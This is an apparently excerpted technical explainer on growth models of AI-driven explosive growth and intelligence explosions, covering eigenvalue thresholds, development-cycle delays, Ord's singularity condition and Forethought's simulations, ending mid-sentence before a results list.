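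Equations can less easily settle how fast an economy can physically expand. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and its best single years reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak across the whole world, without richer countries to copy from. AI might also speed up construction, but Erdil and Besiroglu give no direct evidence that it could do so by this much.

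Finally, people might save less as they get richer. A one-off fall in s wouldn't affect the threshold, because s doesn't appear in the growth-rate equations. If s kept falling by x% a year, the compute equation would gain a term of −x. Beyond the threshold, the feedback terms in that equation increase with growth, so they would outweigh a constant x once growth was fast enough.

Trammell and Korinek argue that saving is unlikely to fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. In the standard theory of saving, people plan for their consumption to grow at a rate of

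$$\frac{\text{rate of return}-\text{impatience}}{\eta},$$

where η measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. With a return of 50%, impatience of 2% and η = 2, they would want their consumption to grow by 24% a year, which is possible only if they invest a lot now. If better technology keeps raising the return, planned consumption growth rises with it. The exception is when η increases quickly enough as people get richer, so that they lose almost all interest in consuming more later. The theory also treats savers as patient planners, and actual saving may depend heavily on who owns the machines. Several papers that Trammell and Korinek review look at the case where most capital belongs to retirees who want to spend it soon.

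After weighing these obstacles and several others, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They treat the obstacles as correlated, because large numbers of highly capable AI systems would probably find ways around several at once if they were very good at solving problems. If they aren't, several obstacles may remain.

Economic data so far show no sign of the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek find that growth isn't rising and that capital and labour are still hard to substitute for each other, but they add that an explosion starting in AI research could arrive with little warning in such data. Jones and Tonetti expect any explosion to take a long time to arrive. Their simulations delay it by 75 years because people still have to do some tasks and become more productive only slowly, according to a summary of their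 talk in the webinar series Markus' Academy.

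## Many coupled sectors and the explosion threshold

In the three-equation model, a unit of output always buys the same amount of compute. Real chips keep improving, and AI can help to design them. This adds another loop, because better software speeds up hardware research and better hardware runs more AI researchers to work on software. Other fields of research can join in too, so a test for explosive growth has to handle any number of technologies. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek develop one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

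### Two technologies that help each other

Let S be the software level and H the quality of hardware, meaning the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys. (S replaces the usual $A$ here because the paper's condition needs $A$ for something else.) Suppose that

$$\dot{S} = S^{0.5}H^{c},\qquad \dot{H} = S^{c}H^{0.5},$$

where c is the strength of the cross-effect. Neither technology could explode alone. With the other one fixed, each follows the single feedback equation with m = 0.5, and its growth fades.

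If both sectors start at 1, they stay equal, and each grows as if its own exponent were 0.5 + c. With c = 0.6, that exponent is 1.1, and both reach infinity after ten units of time. With c = 0.4, it is 0.9, and after ten units of time both have grown about a thousandfold, but their growth rate has halved and keeps falling.

That shortcut works only because the two equations are mirror images. The general method is to collect the exponents in a matrix, with one row for each technology that improves and one column for each technology that helps it:

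$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by a list of percentage increases in S and H gives the percentage increases in $\dot{S}$ and $\dot{H}$. For some lists, the result is the original list multiplied by a single number, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue here comes from equal increases. If S and H both rise by 1%, $\dot{S}$ and $\dot{H}$ both rise by 1.1%, so the eigenvalue is 1.1. The largest eigenvalue is the counterpart of the feedback exponent, m, and with c = 0.4 it is 0.9.

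The two cross-effects needn't be equal. If hardware helps software with an exponent of 0.9 and software helps hardware with an exponent of 0.4, the largest eigenvalue is $0.5+\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}$, which is again 1.1. If one of the cross-effects is zero, there is no feedback loop between the two sectors, and the eigenvalue is only 0.5, however large the other cross-effect is.

Tracing one improvement around the loop gives the same result. With c = 0.6, hardware that is 1% better raises the growth rate of software by 0.6%. Each 1% rise in software lowers that growth rate by 0.5%, because improvements get harder to find. Software can therefore rise by 1.2% before its growth rate returns to its original value. By the same reasoning, 1.2% more software supports 1.44% more hardware, and the increase grows with each further trip around the loop. With c = 0.4, the initial 1% becomes 0.8% and then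 0.64%, and the effect dies out.

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar condition for a single loop, in which the product of three elasticities must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, after allowing for diminishing returns. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes as its algorithms become more efficient. If these were 1.5, 0.5 and 1.2, for example, the product would be 0.9, so the loop would fall just short of the threshold even though two of the three elasticities exceed 1.

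### The general test

For any number of technologies, taking logarithms and differentiating gives one equation per technology:

$$\frac{d\ln g_i}{dt} = \sum_j M_{ij}\,g_j - g_i + b_i n.$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth rate of technology i, $M_{ij}$ is the exponent for technology j's effect on technology i, and $b_i n$ is the contribution of a human workforce that grows at rate n. If no cross-effect is negative and every technology affects every other, at least indirectly, the long-run outcome depends on the largest eigenvalue, ν.

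If ν is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate proportional to n, which means it fades to zero if the workforce is constant. If ν is 1, a constant workforce produces steady exponential growth, while a growing workforce makes growth accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. If ν is above 1, even a constant workforce leads to a singularity.

The proof of the last case is short. The matrix supplies a set of positive weights, adding up to one, with which the feedback on the weighted average of the growth rates is exactly ν. Let P be the geometric mean of the growth rates with those weights. With a constant workforce, ln P rises at ν − 1 times the ordinary weighted average. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric one, so

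$$\frac{dP}{dt}\ \ge\ (\nu-1)P^2.$$

In the single feedback equation, the growth rate obeys the same relation as an equality, with m in place of ν. The singularity therefore comes no later than $1/((\nu-1)P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the initial value of P.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a network whose sectors are AI developers rather than technologies. The developers learn from one another's advances and use one another's tools. Suppose there are three companies, and an advance at any of them leads to further advances 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.2 times as large at each of the other two. No company's internal loop is self-sustaining, but the network as a whole is, because its largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Someone who measured only one company's internal feedback would miss this. The paper's equations describe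 small disturbances around the present state, so an eigenvalue above 1 means that a small advance grows instead of dying out, but does not imply a singularity.

### The condition for an economy with AI

The paper by Davidson and his co-authors combines the technological loops with the investment loop. For an economy with AI, its condition for explosive growth is

$$f_Y+\frac{f_S}{\beta_S}+\frac{f_H}{\beta_H}+\frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A}>1.$$

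Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over: $f_Y$ in the production of goods and services, $f_S$ in software research, $f_H$ in hardware research and $f_A$ in all other research. $A$ now stands for the general productivity of the economy. Each β is the diminishing-returns exponent of that field. The parallel-work exponent, λ, is set to 1, so the field's returns to research, r, equal 1/β. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1 − α.

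This looks much simpler than a matrix because every loop runs through total AI labour, which equals SHK. Here K now counts the machines that a given sum would have bought at the original quality. When all loops share one link, the eigenvalue of the round trip is the sum of what each loop returns.

Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. The research input for software rises by $f_S$%, which supports $f_S/\beta_S$% more software. Hardware gains $f_H/\beta_H$% in the same way. In production, the extra AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. Output is $f_Y$% higher once capital has adjusted. Other research makes the economy $f_A/\beta_A$% more productive, and extra capital multiplies this gain by 1/(1 − α). Compute purchases rise in proportion to output. The sum of the four terms is therefore the percentage of new AI labour that results from the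 original 1%. The condition f + r > 1 in the three-equation model is a special case, with $f_S$ = 1 and no other kind of research.

With $\beta_S$ = 1, $\beta_H$ = 0.2, $\beta_A$ = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the sum is

$$f_Y+f_S+5f_H+0.54f_A.$$

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum at full automation | Automated share at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
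| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, exactly at the boundary |
| Production only | 1 | 100%, exactly at the boundary |
| Other research only | 0.54 | Never reached |

Growth would rise well before automation reached the threshold. If the human workforce grows at the same rate in every sector, these equations imply that automating 7% of tasks everywhere doubles the steady growth rate of output. Automating 10% multiplies it by 3.7, and 12% by 9. The summary in World Commerce Review gives a similar share for a doubling, 8%.

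Current automation figures above 13% don't show that the explosion has begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its R&D with only high-level human supervision. Even if that were the right measure of $f_S$ for the whole field, it would add only 0.26 to the sum, and hardware research would still need to be about 15% automated for the total to reach 1. The share of work that one company's AI systems complete under supervision may also differ a lot from the share of research input in the model, which weights tasks by importance rather than by hours or lines of code.

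### How much depends on hardware

Hardware research supplies 5 of the 7.54 points in the first row of the table. According to World Commerce Review, automating a hardware research task does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In the condition itself, the ratio of hardware research to production is five, and the ratio to other research is about nine. In either case, the low thresholds depend mainly on $\beta_H$, which comes from the historical record of chips. The next table changes only $\beta_H$.

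| $\beta_H$ | Threshold everywhere | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | Never reached |

If improvements in chips became as hard to find as improvements in software, the general threshold would roughly double but still be far below full automation. The claim that automating hardware research is enough by itself is much more fragile.

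The 0.2 figure may not hold. Chip makers spent more and more on factories and equipment as well as research, so comparing chip progress with research effort may credit researchers with gains that came from capital. In the equations, a better design also improves the whole stock of compute at once, whereas actual chips keep the design they were made with. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while a company can deploy better software almost immediately.

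Forethought also considers the hardware loops stronger. It puts the chance of sustaining acceleration at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so they are not independent support for the paper's ranking.

The condition also assumes that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion however large the workforce is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible when automation could greatly multiply the number of researchers, because extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. If the parallel-work exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 in every field, the three research terms would halve and the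 general threshold would rise from 13% to 23%. If the exponent kept falling as the workforce grew, an economy could cross the threshold and later drop back below it.

### From a threshold to a date

The simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, it reaches a singularity within six years. The paper calls the simulation a back-of-the-envelope illustration, and it leaves out bottlenecks. In World Commerce Review, the same researchers cite two trends: the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

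With these shares, the sum is 1 from software, 0.25 from hardware, 0.05 from production and 0.03 from other research, or 1.33. Software alone sits exactly on the boundary, so everything that makes growth explosive comes from the other sectors, and three quarters of it from hardware. The software equation shows how this works. When AI does all the research and $\beta_S$ is 1, the software level cancels out of its own growth rate, leaving

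$$g_S = \delta HK.$$

Doubling the physical computing power doubles the growth rate of software. On a fixed stock of chips, software would grow exponentially.

A simplified version of the equations shows how sensitive the date is to $\beta_S$, the only parameter that varies here. Suppose that AI does all software research and 5% of hardware research, that compute spending and the number of human researchers stay constant, and that $\beta_H$ is 0.2. Software initially triples every year, and hardware initially improves by 35% a year, the old rate for transistors.

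| $\beta_S$ | Sum of the two loops | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 43 |

All three cases are past the threshold, and no existing estimate of $\beta_S$ is precise enough to distinguish between them. The dates depend as much on the initial growth rates. If both technologies initially grew at half these continuous rates, every date would be twice as far away. If $\beta_S$ is 1 but hardware starts at only 5% a year, the singularity arrives in about 21 years instead of 8. In the paper's full model, spending on compute can also grow, which makes the singularity arrive sooner.

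The threshold can also exaggerate the difference between two futures. If people did all of the hardware research in the middle case, there would never be a singularity. But hardware would still improve for a while, and after eight years software's growth rate would be about seven times its initial value. People living through those eight years might find this acceleration as disruptive as a formally explosive one.

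Even a sum far above 1 does not produce a finite-time singularity if improvements take time to reach the research workforce. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that in a software loop with a fixed deployment delay, the software level stays finite at every date, however high the returns to research.

### Automation that outruns bottlenecks

The 13% threshold relies on Cobb–Douglas. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the f in each term of the condition must be replaced by the actual elasticity of labour input with respect to AI labour, which falls as AI labour grows. World Commerce Review calls this effect "endogenous dampening" and cites Jones and Tonetti on it.

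Suppose AI takes over 20% of tasks in every sector and that share then stays fixed. At the start, AI labour is just abundant enough for people to stop doing those tasks. The table shows the sum in the explosion condition as AI labour increases.

| AI labour relative to the start | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

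At σ = 0.5, the economy starts well above the threshold but is far below it after a tenfold increase in AI labour. At 0.83, the strongest bottleneck in the range that Forethought considers likely, the sum is still just above 1 after a tenfold increase but well below 1 after a hundredfold increase. If the growth rates that World Commerce Review cites for compute and algorithms both carried over to AI labour, it would grow tenfold in about a year. The threshold therefore correctly predicts lasting explosive growth from a fixed 13% or 20% of tasks only if σ is at least 1.

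However, AI can keep taking over new tasks. In the paper's extension to complementary tasks, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if it does so fast enough. The task model from the discussion of AI research gives an idea of the speed required. When AI labour is abundant, a sector's labour input is proportional to the human-only share of tasks raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, halving that share quadruples the input.

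Suppose that each 1% rise in AI labour cuts the human-only share by q%. Labour input then rises by q/(1 − σ)%, up to a maximum of 1%, and this ratio takes the place of f in the condition. If it is the same in every sector, it must exceed the familiar 13%, so

$$q>0.13\,(1-\sigma).$$

At σ = 0.5, the human-only share must shrink by at least 14% for every tenfold increase in AI labour. For example, if half of all tasks today require people, that share must be below 43% after the first tenfold increase, 37% after the second and 32% after the third. At σ = 0.83, a 5% cut each time is enough.

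These cuts have to come faster and faster, because in an explosion each tenfold increase in AI labour takes less time than the one before. If the human-only share fell by the same percentage every year, research input would grow at a constant rate and progress would settle into exponential growth. If AI did only software research, on a fixed stock of chips, even the fastest automation could not cause an explosion unless r were above 1, because automating every task only restores the original software loop.

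There is little evidence on whether actual automation will keep pace. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, describe the extension as showing that fast automation of software and hardware research could "in principle" trigger an explosion. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how strongly those tasks would hold back progress. The last few tasks matter most. If 5% of tasks were never automated, labour input at σ = 0.5 could never exceed 400 times what the human workforce could supply alone. That would rule out a singularity, but growth could still accelerate greatly before reaching the limit.

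## Development cycles and delays

In most of the equations so far, each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy each AI system before it can help build the next, and this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach.

### Improvement in steps

Take the feedback equation with m = 2, starting from 1:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2.$$

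The solution is 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinity at time 1. Now suppose that improvement arrives only once per unit of time, and that each step adds the square of the current level:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2.$$

This difference equation gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles with each step, so growth is far faster than exponential. But the level is always finite, because any date comes after a finite number of steps and each step adds a finite amount. Ord points out that this holds whatever function replaces the square, so even adding $e^A$ at each step produces no singularity.

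For the same reason, a simulation can miss a singularity that its equations contain. Programs usually solve a differential equation in small time steps. With steps of 0.1, a simple program for dA/dt = A² gives a level of 6.1 at time 1, when the true solution is infinite. It then continues to about 20 at time 1.2, when the equation no longer has a solution. With steps of 0.01, the level at time 1 is about 30. Modellers can check for this by rerunning the simulation with shorter and shorter steps. If the level at some date keeps rising with each rerun instead of settling, the true solution has probably reached infinity by then.

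Coarse time steps cause errors in a simulation of continuous growth, but AI development may actually proceed in discrete steps, in which case the smooth curve is only an approximation.

### Cycles that keep getting shorter

Steps don't rule out a singularity if they keep getting shorter. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

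$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots = 4.$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Solomonoff's own equations were continuous, and his date for the infinity depended on spending. If a year's spending could initially buy computers equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, he put the infinity 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending it was 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Solving his equations gives dates about 0.1 years earlier. Cutting spending lengthens the wait less than proportionally because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

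The total time for an endless series of cycles can be finite even if speed doesn't double each time. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a quadratic speed-up would be enough but a linear one would not. If the speeds of successive generations are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the cycles in the example start at 24, 6, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the whole series takes about 3.3 years. If the speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the cycles start at 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, and their total grows without limit.

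Now suppose that speed doubles in every cycle, but no cycle can take less than three months.

| Year | Speed with no shortest cycle | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two cases are identical until the minimum takes effect. After that, growth becomes exponential at 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year at the start. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain kept rising from one cycle to the next, growth would stay super-exponential but would never reach infinity in finite time.

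Ord expects development cycles to have a minimum length, and describes an explosion in which automation first shortens the cycles, raising the growth rate. Growth then continues at a fast exponential rate until capability levels out near some ceiling.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to expect a minimum development time. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this at once. If such tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

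### The condition for a singularity

In August 2026, Ord published a theorem that covers all of these cases. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the nth cycle, meaning the time that one trip around the feedback loop takes, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the capability gained in that cycle. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty.$$

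If the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish by some date, and capability exceeds every finite level before that date. Both conditions are necessary. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and they can produce only a finite gain. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many cycles.

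A singularity requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time and capability to grow without limit over those cycles. Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by $2^A$. If capability starts at 1, it is a 620-digit number after four cycles, or just over two years, but there is no singularity because the cycle times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. In another example, the nth cycle takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability then rises by only about 500 units in the first century but reaches infinity seven months later.

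Whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how disruptive its growth would be. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the growth curve.

Cycles can also be irregular. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, improvements arrive at random times, but more often on average as software gets better. Suppose each improvement doubles the software level, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and m is 1.39. Each average wait is then 24% shorter than the last, and the singularity comes after 19 months on average, with a standard deviation of about seven months. Progress comes in steps here too, but the waits have no minimum length. As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty in its date shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining, because the distribution of the time remaining scales with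 the current average wait.

### Why doubling times can mislead

Doubling times are easier to observe than generation times, but they combine the length of a cycle with the size of its gain:

$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}.$$

A cycle that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two months.

Suppose every cycle takes a year, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and they keep halving. This resembles Solomonoff's example, but there is no singularity because each cycle still takes a year. The second cycle contains two six-month doublings, the third contains four three-month doublings, and so on. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

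Another way to model the waiting time is to put a delay into the differential equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=f\big(A(t-T)\big).$$

With a development delay, the current rate of improvement depends on the level of $A$ at a time $T$ earlier. A fixed delay rules out a singularity, because progress during each interval of length $T$ depends only on levels already reached, which are finite. For example, if $f(A) = A^2$, the delay is 1 and $A$ equals 1 up to time 0, then $A$ reaches 2, 4.3 and 13.3 at times 1, 2 and 3. Without the delay, $A$ would become infinite at time 1.

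Growth can be very fast even with delays. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows that in a software loop with r above 1, the logarithm of the software level is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. At that pace, with r = 1.3 and a delay of six months, software that has doubled 10 times will have doubled 13 times after six months and about 17 times after a year.

### How long real cycles take

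AI research contains many simultaneous loops of very different lengths. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, to months for better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, can take seconds. But a model that only redesigned its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements, so the shortest loops are unlikely to sustain an explosion alone.

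Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put the training time of a frontier system at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, whereas a singularity would require them to shrink towards zero.

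Developers can get more training out of the same chips by running them for longer, so the trend toward longer runs doesn't show that shorter ones are impossible. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. It expects training times to reach that limit around 2027.

Much less is public about post-training, in which developers refine a pretrained model, often by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord particularly wants companies to report generation times for pretraining and post-training.

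### Does retraining slow an acceleration?

Forethought's rough research note examines what happens if AI does all the research but each new system has to be trained from scratch. Its two answers differ because they are based on different assumptions about training times when full automation arrives.

The first estimate assumes that software must double about five times before research goes twice as fast, which gives m = 1.2 in the single feedback equation. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company has to use one more software doubling to shorten training, so the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, which lowers m to about 1.17. From the same initial growth rate, the singularity then takes 20% longer to arrive.

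Retraining matters more in extreme cases. If one software doubling would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number needed to two, and the singularity takes twice as long. But retraining never brings m down to 1, so on this analysis it can't stop an acceleration.

That conclusion depends on whether companies can keep shortening training by spreading it over more chips, as Forethought acknowledges. If training could never take less than a month, it would stop getting shorter after about nine and a half doublings, when software had improved roughly 700-fold. With a minimum of one day, software could improve about 500 billion-fold before training stopped getting shorter. Ord's minimum cycle time and Forethought's continuing acceleration are therefore compatible over a large range, the size of which depends almost entirely on the minimum.

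Forethought's second estimate uses a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, before anyone has shortened training runs. Software initially improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. Half the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining, whereas in the comparison case all of it goes to research. The table shows the number of months from full automation to the singularity.

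| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long. With a 100-day first run, most of the early delay comes from the training the system has already had. After 60 days, each unit of computing power spent on training produces four times as much effective training as at the start, but total effective training has risen by only 60%.

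Forethought concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or companies find large improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways to run a model. Neither estimate includes these improvements. The first also assumes that research stops during training, although in practice the two overlap.

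### A reproduction number for AI research

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people that each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, applies the same idea to advances in AI research. Its reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}=\frac{\chi a}{h}.$$

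Capability means how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. When it rises by 1%, research becomes up to a% more productive, but further improvements become h% harder to make (h is σ in the paper). χ is the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, training and deployment. It can be high even if people do much of the work, as long as they check and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

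Suppose a is 3, χ is a half and h is 1.2. A 1% advance then makes research 1.5% more productive and further improvements 1.2% harder. The reproduction number is 1.25, so each small advance leads to another 1.25 times as large. If χ were a third, meaning only a third of the potential gain reached the next system, the reproduction number would be 0.83 and the advances would die out. In the software-only loop, the whole gain reaches the next system, a is λ and h is β, so the reproduction number is r.

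The length of the development cycle doesn't affect whether the system is above or below the threshold, but it limits how fast an advance's effect can grow. Even when research is very fast, the effect can multiply by the reproduction number $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ only about once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, it grows by at most 56% a year. Extra researchers or chips can't raise that limit unless they shorten the cycle or increase the reproduction number.

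Feedback can speed up AI development even when it is too weak to sustain itself. In one of the paper's illustrative runs, the number stays below 1 throughout, but broadly competent AI arrives in year 21 with feedback, compared with year 24 without it.

When organisations learn from one another, the relevant number is the largest eigenvalue for the whole network. This eigenvalue can be above 1 even if no organisation's own reproduction number is, as in the earlier example of three AI companies.

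The paper's simulations compare closed laboratories with an open network of organisations. The open network puts in 20% less research effort, and its development cycle takes six months instead of just under four. Yet it gets from broadly competent AI to much more capable AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. The paper assumed strong sharing in the open network instead of estimating it from data, so the result shows that sharing can outweigh lower effort and a longer cycle, but not how often it would.

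## Ceilings and falling returns

A minimum cycle time limits how fast capability can grow, but it doesn't make growth stop at a finite level. Jones's exponent β doesn't either, because under a power law each improvement is harder to find than the last, but some progress remains possible at every level.

### Damping and the S-curve

The usual way to add a ceiling is to subtract a damping term, which starts out negligible and grows faster than the rest of the equation. Ord begins with ordinary exponential growth:

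$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{A_{\max}}.$$

When $A$ is 1% of the ceiling, $A_{\max}$, the second term cancels 1% of the growth. At half the ceiling it cancels half, and at the ceiling it cancels all of it. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway up and then flattens.

The same damping works on the feedback equation:

$$\dot{A} = kA^m\left(1-\frac{A}{A_{\max}}\right).$$

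If m is above 1, the growth rate rises until $A$ reaches (m − 1)/m of the ceiling, and then falls to zero. The table uses the earlier example, with m = 1.2 and an initial growth rate of ln 3 a year, and adds a ceiling of one million.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 217 | 217 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 37,000 |
| 4.2 | 366,000 | 250,000 |
| 4.3 | 2 million | 590,000 |
| 4.5 | 5.6 billion | 980,000 |
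| 5 | – | 1,000,000 |

After three years the damping term reduces growth by only about 0.02%, so nobody could detect the ceiling from data for that period. The growth rate peaks after about 4.2 years, when $A$ is at a sixth of its ceiling. By then $A$ has completed 17 of its 20 possible doublings, so the equation without a ceiling describes most of them well.

Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems. Progress might stop long before perfect reasoning, at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or the limits of the available training data. A system might also become too large or complex to improve further. Two explosions that start from different systems could therefore end at different levels, and both could stop far short of perfect rationality.

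Ord expects the explosion to have four phases. Growth is exponential at the pace of human research, then super-exponential while the cycles get shorter, then exponential at a much faster pace once the cycles reach their minimum length, and finally it flattens near a ceiling. This sequence assumes that each cycle improves capability by a constant percentage, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't derive.

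### A simulation with falling returns

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the speed and size of an explosion that eventually reaches a limit. In its scenario, the explosion starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

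The simulation moves forward one software doubling at a time. Software had recently doubled about every three months, by Forethought's estimate, and full automation divides that time by an initial speed-up. After each doubling, the next one takes

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the last, where p is the number of times research speed doubles when AI labour doubles. Here r already allows for the fixed supply of experiments, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. The ceiling enters through r, which falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

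| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A year of AI progress here means the recent annual progress from software and compute combined. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so software alone would need two years' worth of its recent progress, or eight doublings, to match it. The median ceiling, at 11 years of AI progress, is therefore 88 doublings away.

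With every input at its median, the run goes as follows.

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | r | Software progress relative to its recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 8 times |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 10.7 times |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 7.4 times |
| 45 | 21 | 0.59 | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 32 | 0.52 | 0.8 times |

Progress accelerates for less than five months and peaks at only a third above its starting rate. The first year brings about 4.4 years of AI progress and the second about 1.4. After 50 doublings, software improves more slowly than it did before automation, even though 38 doublings remain. The distance to the limits matters here mainly because it determines how quickly r falls.

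The damped feedback equation behaves very differently from the simulation because its damping takes effect only when $A$ is near its maximum. With m = 1.2, acceleration lasts until $A$ reaches a sixth of its maximum, by which point most of the doublings have already happened. In the simulation's median run, acceleration lasts for only a sixth of the doublings. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limits, or might collapse long before that.

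The starting value of r makes a large difference. With the other inputs at their medians, r = 0.4 gives about one year of AI progress in the first year, no faster than before automation. With r = 3.6, software makes all 11 years of progress to its ceiling in about eight months.

To combine the uncertainties, Forethought uses a Monte Carlo method, which runs the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It draws the distance to the limits from a uniform distribution and the other three inputs from log-uniform ones, in which equal ratios are equally likely. An initial speed-up between 2 and 4, for example, is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The results are:

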